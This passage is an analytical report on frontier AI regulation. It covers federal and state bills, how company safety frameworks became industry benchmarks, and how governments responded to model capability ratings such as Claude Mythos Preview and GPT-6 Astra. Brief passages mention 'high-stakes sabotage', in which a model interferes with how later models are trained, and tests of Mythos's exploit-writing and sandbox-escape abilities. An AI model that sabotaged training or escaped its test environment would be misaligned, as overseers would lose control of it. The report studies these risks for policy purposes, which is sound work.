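| Stopping a model | Commerce can issue a temporary order | None | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
| Outside evaluators | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Voluntary outside auditor | Registered evaluators, but no licensing |
| State laws | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incidents | No effect | Overrides some state laws in the same areas |

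Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, attacked the draft as soon as it leaked. He thought Anthropic was offering members of Congress more transparency, with little enforcement, in exchange for overriding the most important state laws. He also thought the company feared rules against itself more than the government's inability to restrain everyone. Mowshowitz admitted that he had not yet read the whole bill, so he was relying partly on other people's reading of it.

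Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, who was defending SB 53, a law sponsored by his employer, Encode, gave more detailed reasons. He objected that before stopping a model, officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft also appeared to prevent states from enforcing court orders that suspend a dangerous model. Calvin concluded that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law.

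Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and so also had a law to defend, compared the draft with Anthropic's proposals of June 2026. Anthropic had written at the time that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Bores found the new draft weaker than those proposals, which, if he is right, means it fails Anthropic's condition for pre-emption. He also found it weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered.

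Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi. He credited Anthropic with going further than other leading developers by proposing a bill at all. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by having auditors work for a company continuously and giving them better access to information. But he also thought political support for safety had grown since July, so a new bill should ask for more than the FRONTIER Act, not less.

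He also objected that the government would not license the auditors. AI companies choose and pay them, so auditors might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Registration would identify the auditors to the government without setting a standard for their work.

Bullock offered a possible defence of the weak power to stop a model. A president who disliked one AI company could misuse a broad emergency power against it, and a judge would make that harder. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly thought Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Bullock's defence applies less well to the pre-emption of state laws, which takes power from the states without restraining the president.

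Anthropic has publicly supported stricter rules than its critics say the draft contains. Its June policy called for giving governments the power to block dangerous models. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. Neither statement addresses the objection that the draft would make it harder than it is now to obtain a government order to stop a model.

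### Which duties went beyond practice

Building on existing company practice did not guarantee that a bill would pass. In early 2026, Utah legislators considered HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. It also included duties to protect children using chatbots, so it went somewhat beyond the frontier laws.

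States also adopted some duties that were not existing company practice. All three require incident reports, and two protect whistleblowers, although neither duty came from company frameworks. Both duties leave a company free to decide whether to release a model. Several duties that failed, including New York's proposed ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk, would have given that decision to someone else. Whether a duty left companies in control of releases therefore explains its success or failure at least as well as whether companies already practiced it.

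The state laws on safety frameworks and model reports went further than the practice of companies that had published little, because they made disclosure compulsory and added penalties. For the most careful companies, existing practice was closer to a limit, since the laws set no standard for tests, no acceptable level of risk and no point at which a company must stop. On outside audits, California and New York went no further than company practice in 2025, but Illinois did a year later.

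State law does not yet provide the power to stop a model, and companies do not ordinarily stop one themselves, though the recent pauses may change that. If Karnofsky is right that legislators can more easily require what companies already do, a company that has voluntarily paused a release will find it harder to argue that a compulsory pause is unworkable. The FRONTIER Act would lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it to test that argument.

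## How one company's documents become the benchmark for its competitors

The California and New York laws refer to "industry consensus best practices" without listing them, so an official has little to consult except what the companies publish. One company's document can then become a de facto benchmark, which others use to judge whether a practice is adequate although no authority has prescribed it. Anthropic wanted other companies to be able to adopt its approach, and wrote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

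### From one policy to twelve

The process starts when one company publishes a document and its rivals adopt its structure. Governments and outside raters turn that structure into a list of expected elements, and critics then ask the remaining companies why they lack those elements.

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) dates the next three frameworks to December 2023 (OpenAI), May 2024 (Google DeepMind) and July 2024 (Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software). Anthropic's claim that its two main rivals followed "within a few months" fits OpenAI (three months) better than Google DeepMind (eight). Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

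The order of publication is weak evidence of copying, because the companies had other sources to work from. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government proposed a list of safety practices. Alaga and colleagues describe a rapid review that compared companies' statements with 42 of those practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore see a government checklist before either published a framework. METR was also promoting such frameworks, and it still helps companies directly. On its *Published company policies* page, it provides example drafts and invites frontier developers to ask for support.

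At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three companies had already published theirs, including Google DeepMind, which did so on 17 May, only days before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks.

In August 2024, METR, an outside rater, described nine elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common: capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a procedure for updates. In March 2025, METR checked whether the nine newer frameworks contained them too. METR was describing the frameworks, not endorsing them, but its method made the three earliest documents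 the standard of comparison for the rest.

All nine newcomers included a procedure for updates, and eight included safeguards on released models. Only four set conditions for halting development, and four promised tests that would bring out a model's full abilities. Companies were more willing to adopt elements that did not affect their plans than those that might stop a project or reveal a danger.

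By 2026 the structure was familiar enough that a company could use it to describe its own policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins by setting out the "core components of such Frameworks", as if they were an established kind of document.

Alaga and colleagues went further than METR by proposing grades. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and a rater grades each criterion from A to F. They hoped that companies would try to improve after a poor grade or compete to be "best in class". They also distinguished a good grade from conformity with current practice. They suggest that an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. No company does this, so a rater who used the industry's leader as the benchmark would never mark a company down for lacking such a rule.

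### Why outsiders may treat silence as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers why a company might disclose the quality of its product even when no law requires it. They argued that buyers draw conclusions from a company's silence.

Suppose three AI companies have safety quality of 90, 60 and 30. Each knows its own quality and can prove it. Outsiders know the three figures but not which company has which, so they rate any company that doesn't disclose its quality at the average of all the companies that don't.

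| Companies still silent | Rating of each silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 30 | 60 | The 90, which gains 30 |
| 60 and 30 | 45 | The 60, which gains 15 |
| 30 | 30 | Nobody |

Suppose three AI companies would score 90, 60 and 30 on safety, and outsiders know the scores but not which company has which. If none of them discloses, outsiders assume each company scores the average of 60. This underrates the best company by 30 points, so it discloses. Outsiders then know that the other two average 45, which gives the middle company a reason to disclose as well. Once it does, outsiders can infer that the last company scores 30, although that company has published nothing.

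The result changes if testing a model and publishing the results cost the equivalent of 20 points. The company at 90 still publishes, because it gains 30 points in reputation. The company at 60 would gain only 15, so it stays silent. Outsiders then give it and the company at 30 the same rating of 45, which makes the least safe company look safer than it is.

If disclosure costs 35, the outcome depends on what outsiders already expect. If no company has ever disclosed, the best company, at 90, would gain only 30 by disclosing, so it stays silent. But if outsiders are used to the best company disclosing, they will assume a silent company is one of the other two and rate it at 45. The best company would then lose 45 points by stopping, so it keeps disclosing. An established custom can therefore keep a company publishing documents that it would never have started to publish. The custom breaks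 down if outsiders come to regard silence as normal.

The first company to publish a safety framework can affect its competitors by giving outsiders a reason to question those without one. Before September 2023, no company had a framework, so outsiders could infer nothing from a company's lack of one. Once several had published theirs, outsiders could ask what the others had to hide.

The theory assumes that outsiders know a company has the information and can check what it discloses, but neither is certain in AI. A company may be silent about a dangerous ability because it never tested for it, and outsiders can rarely repeat tests that a company ran before release. In spring 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, commented on the draft of California's expert report and warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that require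 little of them and create no real accountability. If outsiders reward such documents as much as detailed ones, a company can escape the penalty for silence without revealing how good its safety practices are.

CDT also expected the cost of disclosure to rise as models improve. A more capable model may earn more, so delaying its release to finish a report would lose the company more money. The model may also have more dangerous abilities, and describing them could harm the company's reputation. In the example, a company's cost would rise from 20 towards 35, where disclosure depends on outsiders continuing to expect it.

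### Missing reports

In 2023, Google promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". In spring 2025, the newsletter Transformer said that Google had broken this promise, and TechCrunch said that the company was releasing Gemini models faster than it was publishing safety reports. CDT cites both articles and took the lag as a sign that competition was leading companies to disclose less.

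xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The company's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies on safety, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those in the draft. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August, a month after the release.

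The criticism fits the first half of the theory, since journalists and researchers noticed the missing reports and thought worse of the companies. But a company changes its behaviour only if their opinion harms it. CDT argues that businesses need to know the risks of the models they build on, which gives customers a reason to ask for a system card, but this is not evidence that they refuse to buy without one. Publishing a report late also weakens the penalty, because the company can release its model at once and answer the critics weeks later.

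Some developers have not accepted the benchmark, and a company loses little by not having a framework if its customers never expected one. Stelling and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. Six companies that did sign had still not published one.

The theory now applies to fewer cases in California, where a large developer can be fined for a missing report. The law does not specify the details, so a company can still leave them out.

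### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers based at Stanford have tried to measure disclosure across the industry with an annual score out of 100. The score covers much more than safety, including training data, labour and computing power. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators. The researchers updated the indicators and made several stricter for the latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

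| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Updated, several of them stricter |

The rise in scores between 2023 and 2024 seems to fit the theory that companies publish more after scoring badly, but part of it probably came from a change in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, as they had in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

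The later 17-point fall is also difficult to interpret, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index for the first time in 2025 and every company faced stricter questions. The drop therefore does not measure how much information a typical company withdrew. AI21 Labs, by contrast, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

Five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came in the exact middle of the 2025 ranking. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. The companies seem to have treated each other's disclosure as enough, whereas in the simple theory the best company always gains by setting itself apart.

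The 2023 scores also show that a company can be first with one kind of document and behind on another. A month after Anthropic published its policy, its model Claude 2 met 29% of the indicators on risks, compared with 57% each for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 and an average of 24% across all ten developers. On measures to reduce those risks, Claude 2 met 40%, compared with 60% each for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and an average of 26%.

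### Adopting the structure without the substance

In a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the content of all twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

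Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion. Suppose there are two companies and two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 80% on audits and 10% on testing, averaging 45%. The other scores 20% on audits and 60% on testing, averaging 40%. A company that copied the first on audits and the second on testing would score 70%.

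The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by adopting practices already in its competitors' frameworks. The ceiling and the median were furthest apart for governance, at 75% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could have borrowed mature governance practices from other industries but had not done so, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

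Their scores can be set beside METR's list of nine elements to compare substance with structure.

| Company | METR's elements present, March 2025 | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Meta | 8 | 21% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 16% |
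| Cohere | 3 | 8% |

Companies whose frameworks had more of the nine elements tended to score higher. The five with all nine averaged about 26%, compared with about 13% for the four with five or fewer. But Microsoft had every element and scored 18%, only two points more than NVIDIA, which had three. Some companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so small differences mean little.

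The scores suggest that companies copied the most visible part of a framework, the description of how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Anthropic's first policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance, but two years later no other company scored above 25% for having a comparable officer. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

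Frameworks with the same headings can also cover harms of very different sizes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws set the threshold at more than fifty people or $1 billion. A company that used OpenAI's definition would leave out many events that California treats as catastrophic.

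Other companies outscored the leading one on some criteria. On 16 of the 65, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered to have the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for promising annual outside audits and for its risk committee. NVIDIA scored highest on regular safety drills. Companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them soon.

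SaferAI has a stake in the results because it helped G42 write the framework that came third. Siméon Campos, one of the study's writers, argued in 2023 that AI companies should start from established risk-management standards, and he later co-wrote the framework that supplied the study's criteria. Low scores therefore partly reflect his view of what companies should aim for. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because it assessed only frameworks, not research or model cards.

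Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote, and could not tell whether the companies followed through. A company that made strong promises and broke them would score well, while one with careful staff but a short framework would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings can encourage empty promises. Still, the study gives regulators looking for "consensus best practices" a reason not to use the average framework as the standard, because on most subjects at least one company has already promised more.

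### How a benchmark falls

A company that revises its framework can lower the standard for the others. xAI and Google DeepMind both published new versions while Stelling and colleagues were scoring the companies' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside testers would try to defeat its safeguards, and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the August version, it said only that it "may" share information with outside testers and "may" notify the authorities.

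In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced several specific passages with more general ones. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, while the new version referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind (2025), however, said that it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that most needed attention. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a policy or weakens it.

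OpenAI's 2023 framework included a team to look for categories of risk that nobody had listed yet. Few other companies had this element, and OpenAI later dropped it. By the time of SaferAI's study, no company scored above 10% for a promise of this kind.

Some revisions tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that if it did so, it would press the US government to act.

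OpenAI added a clause of this kind on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This contrast is partly misleading, because the old limit already allowed OpenAI to release a more dangerous model if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium". The exception for rivals did loosen the policy, however. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk before release. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

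Google DeepMind followed in September. Its framework now lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's approach has a similar effect. Its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so it does not apply if a competitor has released a model that can do the same.

Anthropic broadened its clause six months before OpenAI adopted one and eleven months before Google DeepMind did, so the exception may have spread between companies as the thresholds did. But it is at least as likely that all three responded to the same competition.

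A simple example shows why critics worry about these clauses. Suppose three companies protect their models at level 3, and each allows itself to match the weakest rival. If one drops to level 2, the other two may follow, and nothing in their policies requires any of them to return to level 3. If one rises to level 4, the others don't have to follow. The Frontier Model Forum has defended flexible thresholds, arguing that a company with fixed ones could lose out to less careful competitors. The same competitive pressure that gives each company a reason to want such a clause could also leave all of them with weaker safeguards.

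### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to address this problem. It argued that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that stopped alone would lose influence to less responsible ones. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
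|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Implied promise to stop training and release | No such promise |
| Planning for future models | Safeguards set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold at automating the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | Risk report every three to six months |
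| Long-term goals | Broad standards, largely undefined | Published roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Weaker rivals | Could lower its own high standard | Starts from a lower standard, and goes higher if others do or if it has a clear lead |

When Anthropic changed the research threshold, it removed a commitment as well as a number. It had promised that if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends that the industry do something similar. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. In their place, it added "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how the company trains or uses later models.

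According to Anthropic's announcement, the roadmap's goals include research into unusually strong information security, central records of all important AI development work, and automated tests that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its public bug-hunting programme. Anthropic will grade its own progress in public. Outside experts must review its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and its models at the time did not yet require such a review.

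Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 negatively at first, then became more positive. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, given its exception for weaker rivals. Keeping both the promise to pause and the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that each new model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They preferred an open admission, with more information about models the company uses internally. Their main criticism was that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own results.

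According to Anthropic, the old policy also discouraged honest reporting, because declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. In terms of the disclosure theory, the policy had strengthened the incentive to withhold bad news. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive by requiring less action after such a declaration.

Anthropic has also added a promise that works against the downward pressure. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. In the three-company case, if one rival rose to level 4, Anthropic would now have to try to follow. The promise binds only Anthropic, and terms such as "significant effort" and "comparable costs" leave Anthropic to judge when it applies.

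Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since paused some testing and releases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and still has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### What competitors did next

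Williams and Freund hoped other companies would copy the risk reports and roadmaps. They also feared others would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

Google DeepMind was the first major rival to revise its framework afterwards, doing so within eight weeks, on 17 April 2026. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, the research organisation to which Williams and Freund also belong, called the new version a meaningful improvement. The company added lower thresholds for "significant" harm, which models would reach before those for "severe" harm. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, with background checks for staff who have sensitive access, a team to deal with insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response.

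Google DeepMind did not adopt Anthropic-style risk reports, and it would involve outside experts only "as needed". Its framework did not say who could block a release. The company may have planned most of the revision before February, which limits what can be inferred from it. The changes are still evidence against the idea that competitors would immediately follow Anthropic in lowering standards. They are no stronger as evidence of a race to the top, because Google DeepMind improved different things from Anthropic.

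In 2026, OpenAI adopted one of Anthropic's recent practices by publishing a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic had made the same division in December 2025. The GovAI reviewer thought the separation unnecessary and welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single document. A regulator who uses either OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents as a benchmark now has to choose between two.

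## Whether a company's capability classification prompts governments to act

Anthropic had planned to persuade governments to act by using evidence from any model that reached one of its thresholds. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made four announcements that tested this idea. In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although none of its thresholds required this.

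Anthropic made the first announcement on 22 May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people make weapons, such as biological weapons. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. On 5 February 2026, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a launch. In all three cases, the company acted as a precaution, without concluding that the model had definitely reached the threshold.

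On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

| Date | What the company did | What governments did in the following weeks | Evidence on a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in June; California's expert group issued its final report on 17 June | Both efforts began before May; the experts cited Anthropic's earlier warning that its next model might need ASL-3 |
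| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology | The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, which favoured federal testing of frontier models for security risks | President Trump had ordered the plan in January |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity | The White House asked Congress in March for a light national law that would override state AI laws | The request pointed away from stricter rules |
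| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Officials warned bank chiefs the same day; three more companies agreed to federal testing by 5 May; Trump signed an executive order on 2 June | Officials named Mythos as a reason for concern |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity | The government reviewed Astra under a voluntary process; Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September | The review process was in place before the rating |

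According to CSIS, Mythos led the White House to explore, for the first time under the current administration, reviewing models before release. The three earlier classifications had therefore not prompted it to do so. Nineteen days after OpenAI's "High" rating in cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote that discussions of AI safety had not yet gained "meaningful traction" at the federal level.

### Why biological thresholds made a weak case

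Anthropic blames part of this slow response on the thresholds. It admitted in February 2026 that it had often been unsure whether a model had passed one, which left it with a "weak external case" for action by governments and other companies.

Its main example is biology. A company can quickly test whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but Anthropic's models now pass most of these tests, so Anthropic can no longer use the tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high, because a person making a weapon also needs materials and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

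Suppose a trial takes nine months and a company releases a new model every three months. By the time the trial ends, the company will have released three newer models. Legislators will therefore never have firm evidence about a model while it is still the latest, and if they act before the trial ends, they must rely on the quick tests.

According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether Mythos had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied its safeguards regardless.

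A higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic asked people with biology doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos, then assessed their feasibility. Every scenario had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos was below the threshold. But it conceded that, on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos and many other models already gave "significant help", because they make expert teams generally more productive. It said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match what it had meant.

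The same test results could therefore support two different classifications, depending on how the company interprets its own wording. Before relying on a classification, an official would have to find out what the company meant by it.

A company that applies safeguards as a precaution may make its model safer, but governments learn from its announcement only that the company could not rule out a danger. Anthropic says it may examine a threshold in less detail if it already has the safeguards that the threshold would require. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about what the model can do.

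### What Mythos could do, and why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic had clearer evidence about Mythos's ability to attack software. In one test, it gave the model 50 kinds of crash in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts at each. Mythos reliably produced working attacks, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

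Outside testers also tried an early version. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated test environment. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small business networks with weak security.

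Outsiders can check claims about software flaws more easily than claims about biological weapons. A software maker can reproduce a reported flaw and fix it, but nobody can safely build a biological weapon to confirm that a model would help. This difference may explain why Mythos had more effect on officials than the earlier biological classifications, though Mythos was also much more capable than the models released in 2025.

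Anthropic did not base its decision to withhold Mythos on its capability thresholds. It states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. It reported the cyber tests in a separate chapter. The case with the largest government response was therefore not strictly one of capability classification.

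### What moved officials

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

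The meeting took place too soon to have been a response to the published system card. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) says that Anthropic briefed senior officials about the model before releasing it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's discussions with the government. If so, the company first prompted officials to act by telling them privately what it had found.

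When officials explained their concern in public, they talked about what the model could do. Bessent called Mythos "a step function change in abilities" on 14 April, the Miami Herald reported. On 3 May, he predicted that other companies' models would make a similar jump, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further on 6 May. He said that future models which might create vulnerabilities should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Neither man mentioned Anthropic's thresholds in these remarks.

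The effect of the model's abilities is harder to separate from the effect of the decision to restrict it, because officials learned of both at about the same time. Withholding a model costs a company sales, so it is a more credible warning than a rating attached to a product on general release. But Anthropic also benefited from withholding this model, because the decision brought it a great deal of attention.

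OpenAI's next models provide some evidence that capability mattered by itself. By early May, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. Here the government asked for a restricted release instead of reacting to one. But it may have gotten the idea from Anthropic, which had given selected partners early access two months before.

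Officials also had reasons to act that were unconnected with Anthropic's disclosure. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that calls Mythos the immediate catalyst. The report also mentions public anxiety about jobs, energy costs and mental health, and officials' wish to avoid blame for a devastating cyberattack. Officials were also interested in whether advanced models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation, had left in March, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then took a larger part in AI policy.

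Bessent's responsibilities probably affected which danger the government acted on. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* credits him with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach. Attacks on banks and payment systems concern a Treasury secretary much more directly than biological weapons do.

The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were fighting in court, so the company was in a poor position to ask the administration for favours. Officials still took its warning seriously, which suggests that they found the evidence convincing or were afraid to ignore it.

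### From compulsory review to a voluntary order

On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of models before their release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. The next day, the Department of Commerce announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements came four weeks before the executive order, so they cannot have resulted from it.

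Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was frustrated because he thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly on Mythos. They also report that drafting the order exposed tensions within the administration.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. The White House had shared a draft with companies two days before the planned signing,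 which asked them to submit certain models at least 90 days before release.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so most of the text survived the delay. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three main steps:

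1. The government develops a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government may together choose which partners receive early access.

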